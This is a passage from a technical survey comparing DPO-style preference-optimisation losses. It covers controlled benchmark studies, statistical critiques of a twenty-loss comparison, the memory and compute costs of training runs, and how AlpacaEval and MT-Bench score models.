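Algebra can show how two losses are related, but only training runs can show which one produces the better model. The papers that introduced the variants can't answer this because each team tested its own loss with its own choice of starting model, data and settings. One team has trained models with eight losses, using the same starting models and data and tuning the settings for each loss. Another researcher compared twenty losses without tuning them individually and reached a similar conclusion from much weaker evidence.

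### Eight losses with tuned settings

Gorbatovski, Shaposhnikov and colleagues compared four pairwise losses (DPO, IPO, SimPO and ORPO) with four pointwise ones in *The Differences Between Direct Alignment Algorithms are a Blur*, first posted in February 2025 and published at the International Conference on Machine Learning in 2026. The pointwise losses are APO-Zero; Noise Contrastive Alignment (NCA), which classifies each response as good or bad; Calibrated DPO (Cal-DPO), which pulls each response's score towards its own target; and Aligned Supervised Fine-Tuning (ASFT), which applies ORPO's odds to each response separately.

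For every loss, the team started from the same SFT model, tried at least six values of beta, usually with three or four learning rates, and kept the best combination. In the main experiments, it trained Llama models with 3 and 8 billion parameters and a 7-billion-parameter Mistral model on UltraFeedback. The team scored them mainly on AlpacaEval 2 and ArenaHard, where a language model again judges the answers. The main AlpacaEval 2 score is the length-controlled win rate, which corrects for the length of the answers. The team also trained the 3B model to summarise Reddit posts, and Qwen 2.5 models on mathematics problems whose answers a program can check.

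Gorbatovski and colleagues had to change ORPO and ASFT before comparing them with the other variants, because each combines SFT and preference training in one stage and has no beta. They moved the SFT into a separate stage, dropped the SFT term from the loss and added a beta. In a preliminary test on the 8B model, the original ORPO, whose advertised advantage was that it saved a training stage, had a length-controlled win rate of 14.8%. The two-stage version reached 24.1%, slightly above DPO's 23.4%. Putting the SFT term back into the two-stage version lowered its score to 13.4%.

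With the learning rate held at its best value, tuning beta raised ORPO's AlpacaEval 2 score by a further 3.46 points and ASFT's by 8.27. On the summarisation task, it raised ORPO's win rate by 7.0 points and ASFT's by 43.4.

After all this tuning, the eight losses compare as follows:

| Loss | Type | Summaries, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 3B | AlpacaEval 2, 8B | 8B, mean of best three settings | Mathematics, Qwen 14B |
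|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DPO | Pairwise | 91.2 | 11.4 | 26.8 | 26.2 | 32.8 |
| IPO | Pairwise | 91.4 | 11.2 | 28.2 | 27.1 | 32.3 |
| SimPO | Pairwise | 91.6 | 10.6 | 27.7 | 27.0 | 31.5 |
| ORPO | Pairwise | 90.2 | 10.7 | 28.3 | 25.7 | 32.8 |
| APO-Zero | Pointwise | 92.6 | 10.4 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 30.8 |
| NCA | Pointwise | 91.8 | 10.3 | 23.2 | 22.5 | 30.8 |
| Cal-DPO | Pointwise | 91.4 | 10.6 | 23.2 | 22.8 | 31.0 |
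| ASFT | Pointwise | 87.2 | 10.6 | 20.8 | 20.3 | 30.8 |
| SFT only | | 35.6 | 5.0 | 10.3 | | 24.0 |

All figures are percentages. The summary column gives win rates against reference summaries, the AlpacaEval 2 columns give length-controlled win rates, and the last column gives the average success rate on six mathematics benchmarks.

On summarisation and on the 3B model, the choice of loss made almost no difference. On the 8B model, all four pairwise losses scored higher than all four pointwise ones, by 5.1 points on average. The same was true on ArenaHard, where the pairwise losses scored 19.0% to 21.5% and the pointwise ones 13.5% to 17.3%. The pairwise losses also did better on Mistral 7B, but by less. On AlpacaEval 2, the pairwise losses IPO and SimPO scored 24.5% and 23.1%, while the pointwise losses Cal-DPO and NCA scored 22.5% and 21.5%.

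Gorbatovski and colleagues report a *p*-value of 0.014 for the split at 8B, from a permutation test, which measures how often a random grouping would look as extreme as the real one. Eight losses can form two groups of four in 70 ways, and only one of these puts the four highest scores in the pairwise group, so the *p*-value is 1/70, the lowest the test can produce. It confirms that the groups don't overlap, but it doesn't show how large the gap is, or whether it exists because one group is pairwise and the other pointwise or because of something else that the pointwise losses share.

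Better evidence comes from losses that use the same score and differ only in how they compare responses. ORPO and ASFT both use log-odds, and at 8B they ended 7.4 points apart. The team also built a pairwise and a pointwise loss from each of two other scores, taken from AlphaPO and a version of f-DPO. On the 14B mathematics model, the pairwise loss won by 2.4 points with AlphaPO's score and by 0.9 with f-DPO's. On the 7B model, the gaps were only 0.2 and 0.3. The f-DPO score did poorly in both forms at 14B, where even its pairwise loss finished 4.4 points below DPO. Gorbatovski and colleagues call the choice of score secondary, which is true of the scores in the eight main losses but not of every possible score.

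Among the four pairwise losses, DPO and its variants showed no clear difference in performance. ORPO led DPO by 1.4 points at 8B, but each score has a standard error (the typical size of its random error) of about 0.8. ORPO also had the best single result, but it fell to last place among the pairwise losses when the team averaged each loss's three best settings. On the mathematics benchmarks, DPO had the highest average at both model sizes, though its lead over ORPO at 14B was negligible.

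These results also qualify the comparison, cited by Liu and colleagues, in which DPO beat two losses without a reference model. With tuned settings, SimPO and ORPO performed about as well as DPO at 8B parameters. They did worse than DPO when Gorbatovski and colleagues cut the SFT data to 1–5% of the full set. A reference model may be useful mainly when the starting model is weak.

### Why the pairwise losses did better

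A pairwise loss depends only on the difference between two responses' scores, so its gradient has no component that raises or lowers both together, whereas a pointwise loss generally has one. Gorbatovski and colleagues suggest that pointwise training uses some of the model's capacity to shift the average score for each prompt, leaving less for ranking difficult pairs. If so, pairwise training should do better only on tasks of intermediate difficulty, because the model has capacity to spare on easy tasks and too little for the shift to matter on very hard ones.

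One test of the idea used tiny neural networks and repeated each experiment with 1,000 random seeds. When the average score did not vary between prompts, the networks were equally accurate whichever loss they were trained with. When half of the prompts had higher scores than the rest, networks with three hidden units were clearly more accurate if they were trained with pairwise losses. The gap was small with one hidden unit and vanished with more than four.

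The experiment shows that the mechanism can work. Showing that it explains the language model results is harder, because the team had no independent measure of how difficult each task was for each model. Without one, small gaps can be attributed to the task being too hard, as at 3B, or too easy, as in summarisation.

DPO's best-documented defect is that the probability of the chosen response falls during training. Pointwise losses directly push up that response's score, but they produced worse models at 8B parameters, so avoiding the defect was not enough to make a loss better.

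The methods were not tuned equally. At 8B, the team tried only one learning rate for SimPO because it relied on published settings for the same data and model size. DPO and IPO did best at the highest learning rate tested, so a higher one might have improved them further. The team also chose settings by their benchmark scores, which slightly inflates every reported result. These flaws could easily change the ranking of the pairwise losses, but they are unlikely to explain a five-point gap between two groups that shared almost no settings.

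### Which components of a variant help

Comparing whole methods cannot show which part of a method is responsible for its score. Zhao, Winata and colleagues therefore broke about ten variants into their components in *RainbowPO* (2024) and added these to DPO one at a time. They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, which Meta had already trained to follow instructions. The model generated five answers to each UltraFeedback prompt, a reward model scored them, and the highest- and lowest-scoring answers became the preference pair.

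Zhao and colleagues then measured the win rate on AlpacaEval 2 with and without the length correction, using GPT-4 and Llama-3-70B as judges. The table gives the average change over these four scores, in percentage points:

| Component | Added to DPO | Added to DPO with length normalisation |
|---|---|---|
| Length normalisation | +1.76 | |
| Mixed reference | +0.04 | +1.59 |
| Contextual scaling | +0.16 | +0.35 |
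| Rejection sampling | +0.09 | -0.93 |
| Target margin | -0.74 | -0.51 |
| IPO's squared loss | -1.21 | |
| SFT term | | -2.26 |

The mixed reference blends the reference model's probabilities with SimPO's constant target. Contextual scaling multiplies the margin by a factor that depends on how uncertain the reference model is about the pair. Rejection sampling selects training responses that resemble those of the optimal model.

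Most of these changes are too small to distinguish from noise, as the standard errors of the GPT-4 scores are about 0.8 with the length correction and 1.5 without it. The evidence is strongest for length normalisation, but it did not give SimPO or ORPO an advantage over DPO in the experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues. This could be because Zhao and colleagues used responses from the model under training, whereas Gorbatovski and colleagues used UltraFeedback's own responses, which come from other models.

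How complete methods compare depends heavily on training time. After one pass over the data, the length-controlled win rates were 48.0% for SimPO, 38.0% for DPO, 35.6% for KTO, 34.8% for IPO and 22.9% for ORPO. Zhao and colleagues then gave DPO and SimPO three passes and adjusted their settings further. SimPO's win rate barely changed, at 48.4%, but DPO's rose to 43.7%, which cut the gap from 10.0 points to 4.7.

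Even that smaller gap appears on only one of the four scores, the length-corrected one with GPT-4 as judge. Without the length correction, SimPO scored 44.6% and DPO 43.9% with the same judge. With Llama-3-70B as judge, SimPO led by 0.8 points with the length correction, and DPO led by 1.7 points without it.

Zhao and colleagues combined length normalisation, the mixed reference and contextual scaling in RainbowPO, which reached 51.7%. This is 8 points above their best DPO run with GPT-4 as the judge, but less than 4 points above it with Llama-3-70B as the judge. About one point came from a change to the learning-rate schedule, not the loss. They also chose components and settings using the same benchmark on which they report results, and a method with more adjustable parts benefits more from such a search. RainbowPO may well be better than DPO on this benchmark, but its advantage on new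 prompts is probably smaller than 8 points.

### Twenty losses with fixed settings

*Do Post-Training Algorithms Actually Differ?* (Li, 2026) compared far more losses, 20 in total. With each loss, Li trained a Qwen 2.5 model with 1.5 billion parameters five times, using different random seeds, and tested it on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems with 1,319 test questions. The preference pairs came from the model's own attempts at the training problems. All runs used the same code, optimiser and data, so differences in implementation could not favour any loss.

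DPO solved 49.8% of the problems on average. Eleven losses scored higher and eight scored lower, ranging from ORPO at 53.9% to SimPO at 38.2%. Comparing 19 losses with DPO gives 19 chances for one to look better or worse by luck, so Li applied a Bonferroni correction, which divides the usual significance threshold of 0.05 by the number of comparisons. At the corrected threshold of 0.0026, no loss was significantly better than DPO, and only SimPO was significantly worse. Li concludes that changing the loss makes a difference of about one point, and that practitioners can safely use the original DPO.

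Some of the losses appear to differ from one another, so the published scores don't support the claim that they are nearly interchangeable. Without SimPO and AlphaPO, the two lowest, the average scores of the other 18 losses range from 45.8% to 53.9%. The variance of these averages is about 5.8, while run-to-run noise alone would produce a variance of about 1.1. However, none differs reliably from DPO, which is in the middle of the table.

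The settings could explain much of that variation. Li did not tune the losses individually and argues that tuning would be unlikely to change the conclusion. But in experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, beta alone changed ORPO's score by 3.5 points and ASFT's by 8.3. Li used a beta of 0.1 for DPO, IPO, KTO and SimPO. When Gorbatovski and colleagues tuned the 7B Qwen model on mathematics, the best value they found was 0.1 for DPO and 20 for SimPO, so Li's shared value may have favored DPO and put SimPO at a large disadvantage.

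Li describes the settings as each method's published defaults, but for SimPO they are a beta of 0.1 and a target margin, gamma, of 0.5, while Hugging Face lists 2.5 and 1.375 for reproducing the paper. To reach the target, the chosen response's average log-probability per token must exceed the rejected response's by gamma divided by beta. That gap is 0.55 at the listed settings and 5 at Li's, where the typical chosen token must be about 150 times as probable as the typical rejected one.

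In the coffee stain example, where the difference per token is 0.10, SimPO at Li's settings pushes the margin up with a strength of 0.62. If the difference grows to 1.0, the strength falls only to 0.60, whereas at the listed settings it falls from 0.75 to 0.25. Li's version of SimPO therefore pushes almost as hard on pairs that the model already ranks correctly as on those it gets wrong.

SimPO's loss of 11.5 points thus mainly reflects an unsuitable setting. SimPO may still be somewhat weaker than DPO at mathematics. With tuned settings, the 7B Qwen model of Gorbatovski and colleagues solved 78.9% of GSM8K problems after SimPO training and 83.0% after DPO.

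A separate experiment by Li makes the ranking of SimPO look even less stable. On a 7B model, SimPO came first with 85.8%, followed by DPO with 83.9%, and Li presents this as a complete reversal caused by model size. The lead amounts to 26 questions, and these scores count an answer only if the model writes it in the expected format. Under a more flexible rule, SimPO scored 81.0% and DPO 85.0%. The reversal therefore reflects how the models formatted their answers at least as much as how well they solved the problems. Li also trained the 7B models with LoRA, which trains only a small set of added parameters, though a check at 3B found little difference between LoRA and full training.

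### What Li's comparison could have detected

Li states that five seeds per loss give an 80% chance of detecting a gain of one percentage point. The published spreads imply a far larger figure. DPO's five scores have a standard deviation of 2.27 points. If another loss varies by the same amount, the standard error of the difference between the two averages is

$$\sqrt{\frac{2.27^2}{5}+\frac{2.27^2}{5}} \approx 1.44$$

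With so few runs, a difference must be about 4.3 times its standard error to pass the corrected threshold, so a variant would have to beat DPO by 6.2 points in the experiment to count as significant. Because chance can lower a measured gain as well as raise it, a variant needs a true advantage of about 7.7 points to have an 80% chance of passing. A variant with a true advantage of 4 points would fail to pass about four times in five.

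Li's figure would be wrong even without the correction for multiple comparisons. Li counts one point as a difference of 0.8 standard deviations. With five runs per loss and the usual significance threshold of 0.05, a test would detect a difference of that size only about one time in five.

ORPO beat DPO by 4.1 points (*p* = 0.013). The 95% confidence interval for the gain runs from about 1 to 7 points, but after correcting for all 19 comparisons it runs from a loss of about 2 points to a gain of about 10. The data are therefore compatible with no improvement, but also with one that most practitioners would want. The same uncertainty applies to the second-placed loss, DPOP, which gained 3.9 points. Li's experiment makes very large gains over DPO unlikely at these settings, but gains of the size that variant papers usually claim remain possible.

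A programming error adds to the doubt. The code that shuffles the training data ignored the random seed, so many runs that should have differed saw the data in the same order. Li later found and fixed the error, then retrained five methods at 1.5B parameters with three seeds each. Their ranking stayed the same, but DPO's score fell from 51.2% to an average of 49.1% and SimPO's from 43.4% to 38.7%. The order of the training examples can evidently affect scores as much as many changes to the loss.

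For 12 of the 20 losses compared, all five seeds ended with exactly the same final loss value. If those runs were identical, five of them provide no more information than one. Yet Li reports some variation in accuracy for all 20 losses, and doesn't explain how identical training could lead to different scores when the model always picks its most probable next token. Until someone explains this, the spreads in the table and every significance test that uses them are uncertain.

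### Why SimPO and ORPO come out so differently

Gaikwad's program Opal placed SimPO and ORPO in the same class of equivalent methods. But in Li's comparison, ORPO finished first and SimPO last, 15.7 points behind, while in the one-pass comparison by Zhao and colleagues, SimPO finished 25 points ahead of ORPO. Neither result should occur if the two methods were interchangeable in practice.

ORPO's SFT term explains most of the conflict. Opal classifies ORPO by its comparison between two responses, but most of the full ORPO loss can come from imitating the chosen one. Whether imitation helps depends on the task. In Li's experiments on the 1.5B model, plain SFT on the dataset's own solutions reached 54.4%, well above DPO and close to ORPO's 53.9%, so ORPO had an advantage because its loss includes SFT.

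Zhao and colleagues started with a model that had already gone through extensive instruction training, and the chosen responses were the model's own, so it had little to learn from imitating them. After training with ORPO, the model scored 22.9%, the same as before.

The strength of the preference term also differed. Zhao and colleagues show that when two responses have similar average probabilities per token, ORPO's comparison behaves like SimPO's without a target margin. Its effective beta is

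$$\frac{1}{1-p_r}$$

where *p<sub>r</sub>* is the rejected response's average probability per token. In the coffee stain example, this comes to about 1.7. Li's SimPO had a beta of 0.1 and a distant target, so the two comparisons were far from equivalent even before ORPO's SFT term came into play.

Gorbatovski and colleagues removed both differences by dropping ORPO's SFT term and tuning beta for each loss. ORPO and SimPO then scored 10.7% and 10.6% on AlpacaEval 2 at 3B, and 28.3% and 27.7% at 8B. On mathematics at 14B, their scores differed by 1.3 points. The algebra is good for predicting how the preference terms compare when their settings suit them, but it poorly predicts how complete methods compare as people actually run them.

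### How large the differences are

The loss is only one of several choices in preference training, and earlier studies had tried to separate them. According to Li, *Unpacking DPO and PPO* (Ivison et al., 2024) distinguished the effects of data, training procedure and loss, but with only two or three algorithms. *RLHF Algorithms Ranked* (Spangher et al., 2025) compared 17 algorithms in 3,500 runs. Li objects that it used a single model size and so could not detect changes in ranking with scale, but Li's own comparison of 20 losses has the same limitation.

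In the controlled experiments, preference training itself had the largest effect. At 8B, DPO raised the SFT model's length-controlled win rate from 10.3% to 26.8%. Using a pairwise loss instead of a pointwise one added about 5 points to that win rate, about 1.5 points on mathematics at 14B, and almost nothing at 3B. The advantage of pairwise losses is the best-supported difference between types of loss, and DPO already used a pairwise loss.

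Pairwise losses with tuned settings differed by at most 1.4 points on AlpacaEval 2, which is within the noise. The main exception is SimPO's advantage of almost 5 points in the experiments by Zhao and colleagues. That advantage may be real for models that train on their own responses, but it needs to be confirmed on a measure other than GPT-4's length-corrected ratings.

The starting model and the data have larger effects than the choice of loss. Tuned DPO scored 43.7% in one of these studies and 26.8% in the other, although both used Llama models of about the same size and the same set of prompts. One team started with a model that Meta had already trained to follow instructions and used that model's own responses, while the other started with a model trained only with SFT and used responses from other models. The 17-point gap is several times larger than any difference between tuned pairwise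 losses. We can't tell how much of it comes from the model and how much from the data, but it is consistent with Lambert's view that both matter far more than the algorithm.

Collecting new responses from the model during training can also matter more than changing the loss. In Li's experiments with a 1.5B-parameter model, a version of GRPO that does this solved 58.0% of the GSM8K problems, 8.9 points more than DPO. But with a 0.5B model it scored 1.5 points less than DPO, so the benefit seems to depend on the model already solving enough problems to learn from its correct answers.

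Li also reports that the differences between methods almost disappear on other tests. After training on GSM8K, the 1.5B models averaged between 59.0% and 59.5% on three general reasoning benchmarks. The model had scored 59.3% before this training, so the training barely affected those abilities, and we can't tell from these scores whether the methods are equally good.

Differences in training settings help explain how so many papers could report an improvement over DPO. For 8B models, the best beta that Gorbatovski and colleagues found for DPO was 0.003, far below the 0.1 that Zephyr had popularized. In Zhao and colleagues' experiments, extra passes over the data and further tuning raised DPO's score by 5.7 points. A team that tuned its own loss but ran DPO only once, with familiar settings, could therefore report a gain of several points even if the two losses were equally good.

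## What it costs to produce a variant paper

Tuning DPO as carefully as a new loss takes extra training runs, and running the same hyperparameter search for many losses takes far more. Small budgets alone may explain weak baselines if these runs are expensive, but not if they are cheap. The cost of a run depends mostly on the size of the model and how many of its parameters the team trains.

### What each method keeps in memory

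Training a network takes much more memory than running it. A frozen model with 16-bit weights needs 2 bytes per parameter, or 14 GB for 7 billion parameters. Training also requires a gradient for every parameter, a more precise copy of the weights, and two running averages that Adam, the standard optimiser, uses to set the size of each step. In the usual setup, the total is 16 bytes per parameter, or 112 GB for the same model.

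RLHF with PPO involves four networks. The language model and a value model, which estimates how much reward an unfinished response will earn, are both under training. The reference model and the reward model are frozen. If all four have 7 billion parameters, the totals compare as follows:

| Method | Under training | Frozen | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|
| PPO | Policy, value model | Reference model, reward model | 252 GB |
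| DPO | Policy | Reference model | 126 GB |
| DPO with stored reference outputs | Policy | None | 112 GB |
| SimPO or ORPO | Policy | None | 112 GB |

These figures exclude the intermediate results stored for computing gradients, which grow with batch size and response length. Teams can also reduce PPO's total by using smaller helper models. *ORPO* (Hong, Lee and Thorne, 2024), for example, used a reward model of only 350 million parameters for its PPO baselines.

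The step from PPO to DPO halves the memory, but dropping the reference model saves only about a tenth more. In *SimPO*, Meng, Xia and Chen (2024) report that their loss used about 10% less memory per GPU than an ordinary implementation of DPO. *Length-Controlled Margin-Based Preference Optimization without Reference Model* (2025), which introduces a variant called LMPO, reports 69 GB for SimPO and 77 GB for DPO. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (2026) puts the saving at 70 to 140 GB for a 70-billion-parameter model, compared with the 1,120 GB that training such a model takes.

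DPO can match SimPO's memory use by running the reference model separately and storing its outputs in advance, as Meng and colleagues acknowledge in a footnote. Lambert says this reduces peak memory by 50%. That would be right if both models held only their weights, but it overstates the reduction when Adam trains the whole policy.

### How much computation each method needs

For each preference pair, DPO needs four forward passes, because it runs two responses through two models. ORPO needs only two, half as many, as Hong and colleagues point out. Total computation falls by less, because the policy, unlike the reference model, also needs a backward pass to compute the gradients, which takes about twice as much computation as a forward pass. If a forward pass on one response counts as one unit, DPO takes eight units per pair and a loss without a reference model takes six, a saving of a quarter.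 Meng and colleagues measured a roughly 20% reduction in running time for SimPO.

Some variants take longer to run than DPO. KTO needs an additional forward pass to estimate its reference point, and in Li's runs on a 7-billion-parameter model it took about 460 minutes, against 360 for DPO and 330 for SimPO. In *KTO*, Ethayarajh, Xu and colleagues (2024) also tried a version of their loss without a reference model, which they say uses less memory than any existing method because it processes single responses instead of pairs. However, it scored 47.5% on GSM8K, against 53.5% for standard KTO.

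The large difference in compute is between these losses and methods that generate text during training, which need another pass through the network for every token the model writes. Li's version of GRPO is lighter than PPO because it has no value model, but a run at 1.5 billion parameters still took 2.8 GPU-hours, compared with 0.33 for a DPO run. A researcher who works on DPO's loss can try about eight ideas in the GPU time that one run of online reinforcement learning takes.

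### When a run fits on one GPU

The largest GPUs in the variant papers have 80 GB of memory. Fully training a 7-billion-parameter model takes at least 112 GB, so one GPU isn't enough, though it is enough for a 3-billion-parameter model. Larger models fit on one GPU only if the team trains a small part of them.

The usual way to do this is low-rank adaptation (LoRA), which Hu and colleagues at Microsoft introduced in 2021. LoRA freezes each weight matrix *W* and trains two thin matrices, *B* and *A*, whose product it adds to the original:

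$$W' = W + \frac{\alpha}{r}BA$$

The rank *r* is the width of the thin matrices, and α scales their effect. Li used a rank of 16 and an α of 32. A matrix with 4,096 rows and columns has 16.8 million entries, while *B* and *A* together have 131,072, or 0.8% as many. For a 7-billion-parameter model, this leaves roughly 40 million parameters to train, and their gradients and optimiser data take less than 1 GB of memory. Training needs about 15 GB in total, plus memory for the intermediate results.

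LoRA also removes the main reason for avoiding a reference model. Switching off the added matrices turns the policy back into the model it started from, so one copy of the weights can serve as both the policy and the reference model.

Quantization reduces memory use further by storing the frozen weights with fewer bits. At 4 bits each, 7 billion weights take 3.5 GB instead of 14. *QLoRA* (Dettmers et al., 2023) combined quantization with LoRA to train a 65-billion-parameter model on a single 48 GB GPU. With LoRA alone, a DPO run on Li's 7-billion-parameter model took about six hours on one 80 GB Nvidia H100, or about $18 at Li's price of $3 an hour.

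### The hardware behind the best-known results

Several of the best-known results took more than one GPU. For Zephyr, Tunstall and colleagues used 16 A100s, the generation of Nvidia GPUs before the H100. Each experiment typically took two to four hours, or 32 to 64 GPU-hours. They didn't use LoRA, though they expected it to give similar results. Meng and colleagues ran all of SimPO's training on eight H100s. The LMPO paper used four A100s for its 8-billion-parameter model and says that four 48 GB GPUs are enough for a 7-billion-parameter one.

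The KTO experiments used models of up to 30 billion parameters. At 16 bits, the weights and gradients of the largest model take 120 GB before any optimiser data, so full training on one GPU is impossible. The ORPO experiments used models from 125 million to 7 billion parameters, and the smaller ones would easily fit on one GPU.

A typical variant paper needed one server with four or eight GPUs for a few hours per run. That is little compute by the standards of AI companies, but more than a laptop or a single graphics card provides. A student with one large GPU could still do the same kind of work with LoRA or a smaller model.

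### How shared parts leave one function to write

Besides paying for computation, a research group working alone would have to collect preference data, train a starting model and write the training code. By early 2024, groups could download all three. The UltraFeedback dataset supplied the preferences, and Hugging Face had released Zephyr's SFT checkpoint and included a working DPO trainer in its TRL library. The company's Alignment Handbook added the scripts and settings used to train Zephyr.

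Variant papers relied heavily on these parts. Ethayarajh and colleagues started some of their KTO experiments from Zephyr's SFT checkpoint and trained on UltraFeedback. Hong and colleagues also used UltraFeedback, ran their DPO and PPO baselines with TRL, and took several competing models' scores from public leaderboards. Meng and colleagues built SimPO's code on the Alignment Handbook.

SimPO then became a starting point for other papers. LMPO takes its value of beta and its evaluation settings from SimPO and mainly cites SimPO's published results, though it also reproduces the experiments using SimPO's code. Such reuse makes papers easier to compare, but it also carries over any flaws in the original baselines.

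What remains for the new paper to supply can be very short. Lambert says in his lecture that a variant is often a one-line change. With the margin from the DPO code computed as before, three published losses differ like this:

```
loss = -F.logsigmoid(margin)     # DPO:   0.55
loss = (margin - 0.5) ** 2       # IPO:   0.04
loss = torch.relu(1 - margin)    # hinge: 0.70
```

The numbers are the losses for the coffee stain example, where the margin is 0.3. SimPO needs slightly more code, because it divides by the length of each response. Deriving a loss and explaining why it should work may still take months, and IPO came with a substantial theoretical argument. But testing an idea takes minutes of programming, with or without a theory behind it.

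### A minimal paper and a fair comparison

Suppose a team tests a new loss at nine settings (three values of beta and three learning rates) and runs DPO once with familiar settings. That makes ten runs. In the experiments by Gorbatovski and colleagues, each configuration took three to six hours on eight A100s, or about 36 GPU-hours on average if one takes the middle of the range. Li's price of $3 an hour gives the following training costs:

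| Project | Runs | GPU-hours | Cost |
|---|---|---|---|
| New loss and one DPO run, 1.5B, one GPU | 10 | 3 | $9 |
| New loss and one DPO run, 7B with LoRA, one GPU | 10 | 60 | $180 |
| New loss and one DPO run, 8B, full training | 10 | 360 | $1,080 |
| Eight losses at 24 settings each, 8B, full training | 192 | 6,900 | $20,700 |

Evaluation, failed attempts and a second starting model would add to these figures. Li's price is for H100s, which usually cost more to rent than A100s. The minimal 8B project occupies an eight-GPU server for less than two days, while the comparison of eight losses occupies it for 36. Gorbatovski and colleagues report about 651 GPU-days for all their experiments, which would cost around $47,000 at the same price and occupy the server for 81 days.

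The difference gives authors a financial reason to tune their own loss and spend less on tuning the others. But some variant papers did far more than the minimum. Meng and colleagues searched settings for eight competing methods as well as SimPO. They warn that earlier papers may have underestimated how much tuning matters, which would have made those papers' baselines too weak. Trying every combination in their published ranges would take 244 runs for each of the four starting models they used. They found that many variants "do not empirically present an advantage over standard DPO".

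That finding appeared in May 2024 in a paper that introduced its own variant, so researchers had early evidence that many of the losses added little. The hyperparameter search was still uneven, because the published ranges allow 48 combinations for SimPO and 12 for DPO. The lowest beta for DPO was also 0.01, above the 0.003 that Gorbatovski and colleagues later found best for an 8B model.

Doing less tuning doesn't always favour the new method. Ethayarajh and colleagues used DPO's default learning rate for every method in most of their experiments, although they found that their own method, KTO, usually works best at a rate two to ten times higher.

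### Why cost doesn't explain the lack of comparisons

Comparing losses at small scale is inexpensive. Li's whole project took about 240 runs and 235 H100-hours, or $705. Training for the comparison of 20 losses, with five seeds each, took only about 30 GPU-hours, or $90. Li argues that groups with modest computing power can afford this kind of benchmarking.

The comparison was so cheap partly because it used only five runs per loss, too few to detect small gains. A better design would still be affordable. If scores vary between runs as much as DPO's did, with a standard deviation of 2.27 points, an 80% chance of detecting a one-point gain at Li's corrected threshold requires about 150 runs per loss, or roughly 3,000 runs for 20 losses. Training takes about 0.3 GPU-hours per run and evaluation takes about as long, so the total is around 1,700 GPU-hours, or $5,000. Tuning each loss at 24 settings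 beforehand would add about $800.

A large and careful comparison at 1.5 billion parameters would therefore have cost less than a third as much as tuning eight losses at 8 billion. The results may not hold for larger models. The advantage of pairwise losses, for instance, appeared at 8B and was almost absent at 3B. But the comparison would at least have shown which losses were worth testing at greater expense. Cost can explain why few teams settled the question for the models people wanted to use, but not why so few ran the cheaper comparison.

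### What university researchers can afford

A budget of $20,000 would usually be harder for a university department to afford than for a company. *$100K or 100 Days* (Khandelwal et al., 2024) surveyed 50 academic researchers at 35 institutions about their computing resources. Two-thirds rated their satisfaction at 3 or less out of 5, and only about a tenth had access to H100s. The sample is small, and GPU access has probably changed since, but the survey suggests that many academics would have struggled to reserve a full server for a month.

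These limits make DPO variants attractive for reasons unrelated to publishing. PPO on a 7B model needs at least four 80 GB GPUs for the networks in the table above, and a lot of engineering. Training with a new loss needs one GPU with LoRA, or one server for an afternoon. Lambert considers this lower barrier to entry the most important effect of DPO and similar methods. University researchers who wanted to study preference training in 2024 could run few other experiments, so one would expect much of their work to focus on the loss even if they cared only about the science.

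The same limits apply to new losses and to studies of old ones, however. A team with enough compute for ten runs of its own variant could instead use those runs to test whether DPO with a better beta performs as well.

### Automated search for losses

If a loss is one line of code and a benchmark returns one score, a program can do the searching. Lu, Holt and colleagues showed this in *Discovering Preference Optimization Algorithms with and for Large Language Models* (2024). They gave GPT-4 a set of existing losses with their scores and asked it to write a new one as code. The system trained a model with the new loss, measured its score on MT-Bench and returned the result to GPT-4, which then proposed another. After about 100 losses, Lu and colleagues selected one that they named DiscoPOP:

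$$\mathcal{L}_{\mathrm{DiscoPOP}} = \big(1-\sigma(m/\tau)\big)\log\!\big(1+e^{-m}\big) + \sigma(m/\tau)\,e^{-m}$$

Here *m* is DPO's margin and τ is 0.05. As the margin rises through zero, the formula shifts from its first part, the DPO loss, to its second, an exponential loss. Every margin is zero when training starts, and at that point DiscoPOP strangely pushes margins down with a strength of 0.78, while DPO pushes them up with a strength of 0.5. At the example pair's margin of 0.3, DiscoPOP pushes up with a strength of 0.73, against DPO's 0.43.

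Lu and colleagues report that DiscoPOP also did well on tasks that weren't used in the search. Still, nobody would have derived a loss that starts by favouring the rejected response, and it isn't clear whether that feature helps or the search just happened to keep it.

In 2024, GPT-4 supplied only the formula, and the surrounding program ran each experiment. Coding agents in 2026 can also write the training script, start the run and fix errors. At the speed of Li's 1.5B experiments, an agent with one H100 could train and evaluate about 40 new losses a day for less than $2 each, so producing another loss with a respectable score is worth very little in itself.

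False gains also become easier to find. Suppose an agent tries 40 losses, each exactly as good as DPO, and runs each once. With the spread that Li reports for DPO, the best will score about 5 points above DPO's true average by luck alone, which is more than the lead of the top-ranked loss in Li's table. Such a search is informative only if someone then repeats the winning runs with new seeds and on test questions not used in the selection.

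## What AlpacaEval and MT-Bench reward

A program can check the answer to a school mathematics problem but not the quality of a travel article, so many of the best-known variant papers used a language model to judge responses to open-ended requests, usually through AlpacaEval 2 or MT-Bench. The improvements they could report therefore depended on what the judge preferred.

### From answers to a score

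*Judging LLM-as-a-Judge with MT-Bench and Chatbot Arena* (Zheng, Chiang and colleagues, 2023) introduced MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions, ten in each of eight categories such as writing, mathematics and coding. In one, the model writes a travel post about Hawaii, then rewrites it so that every sentence starts with the letter A. GPT-4 grades each answer from 1 to 10, and the final score is the average of the 160 grades. *From Live Data to High-Quality Benchmarks* (Li, Chiang and colleagues, 2024) puts the price of one evaluation at $10.

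AlpacaEval 2 compares answers instead of grading them. It has 805 single-turn prompts from several public datasets, each with a stored baseline answer from GPT-4 Turbo. For each prompt, the judge (also GPT-4 Turbo) receives the new model's answer and the baseline answer in random order and outputs a probability that the new model's answer is better. The average of these probabilities is the win rate, so a model exactly as good as the baseline would score 50%.

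According to AlpacaEval's documentation, judging costs less than $10 and takes less than three minutes. Human annotators cost the benchmark's makers $300 and took about ten hours per 1,000 comparisons. At that rate, human evaluation on all 805 prompts would cost about $240.

This difference in cost matters most when a team tunes its loss function. Training an 8-billion-parameter model at 24 settings costs roughly $2,600 at the prices used earlier. Scoring all 24 models on AlpacaEval 2 adds at most $240, whereas human annotation would add about $5,800, more than twice the cost of training.

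### How the length correction works

The first versions of AlpacaEval did not adjust for answer length, and longer answers were more likely to win. In *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval*, Dubois, Galambosi and colleagues (2024) measured the effect by adding one sentence to the prompt. Asking GPT-4 Turbo for as much detail as possible raised its win rate against its ordinary answers from 50% to 64.3%, while asking it to be concise lowered the rate to 22.9%.

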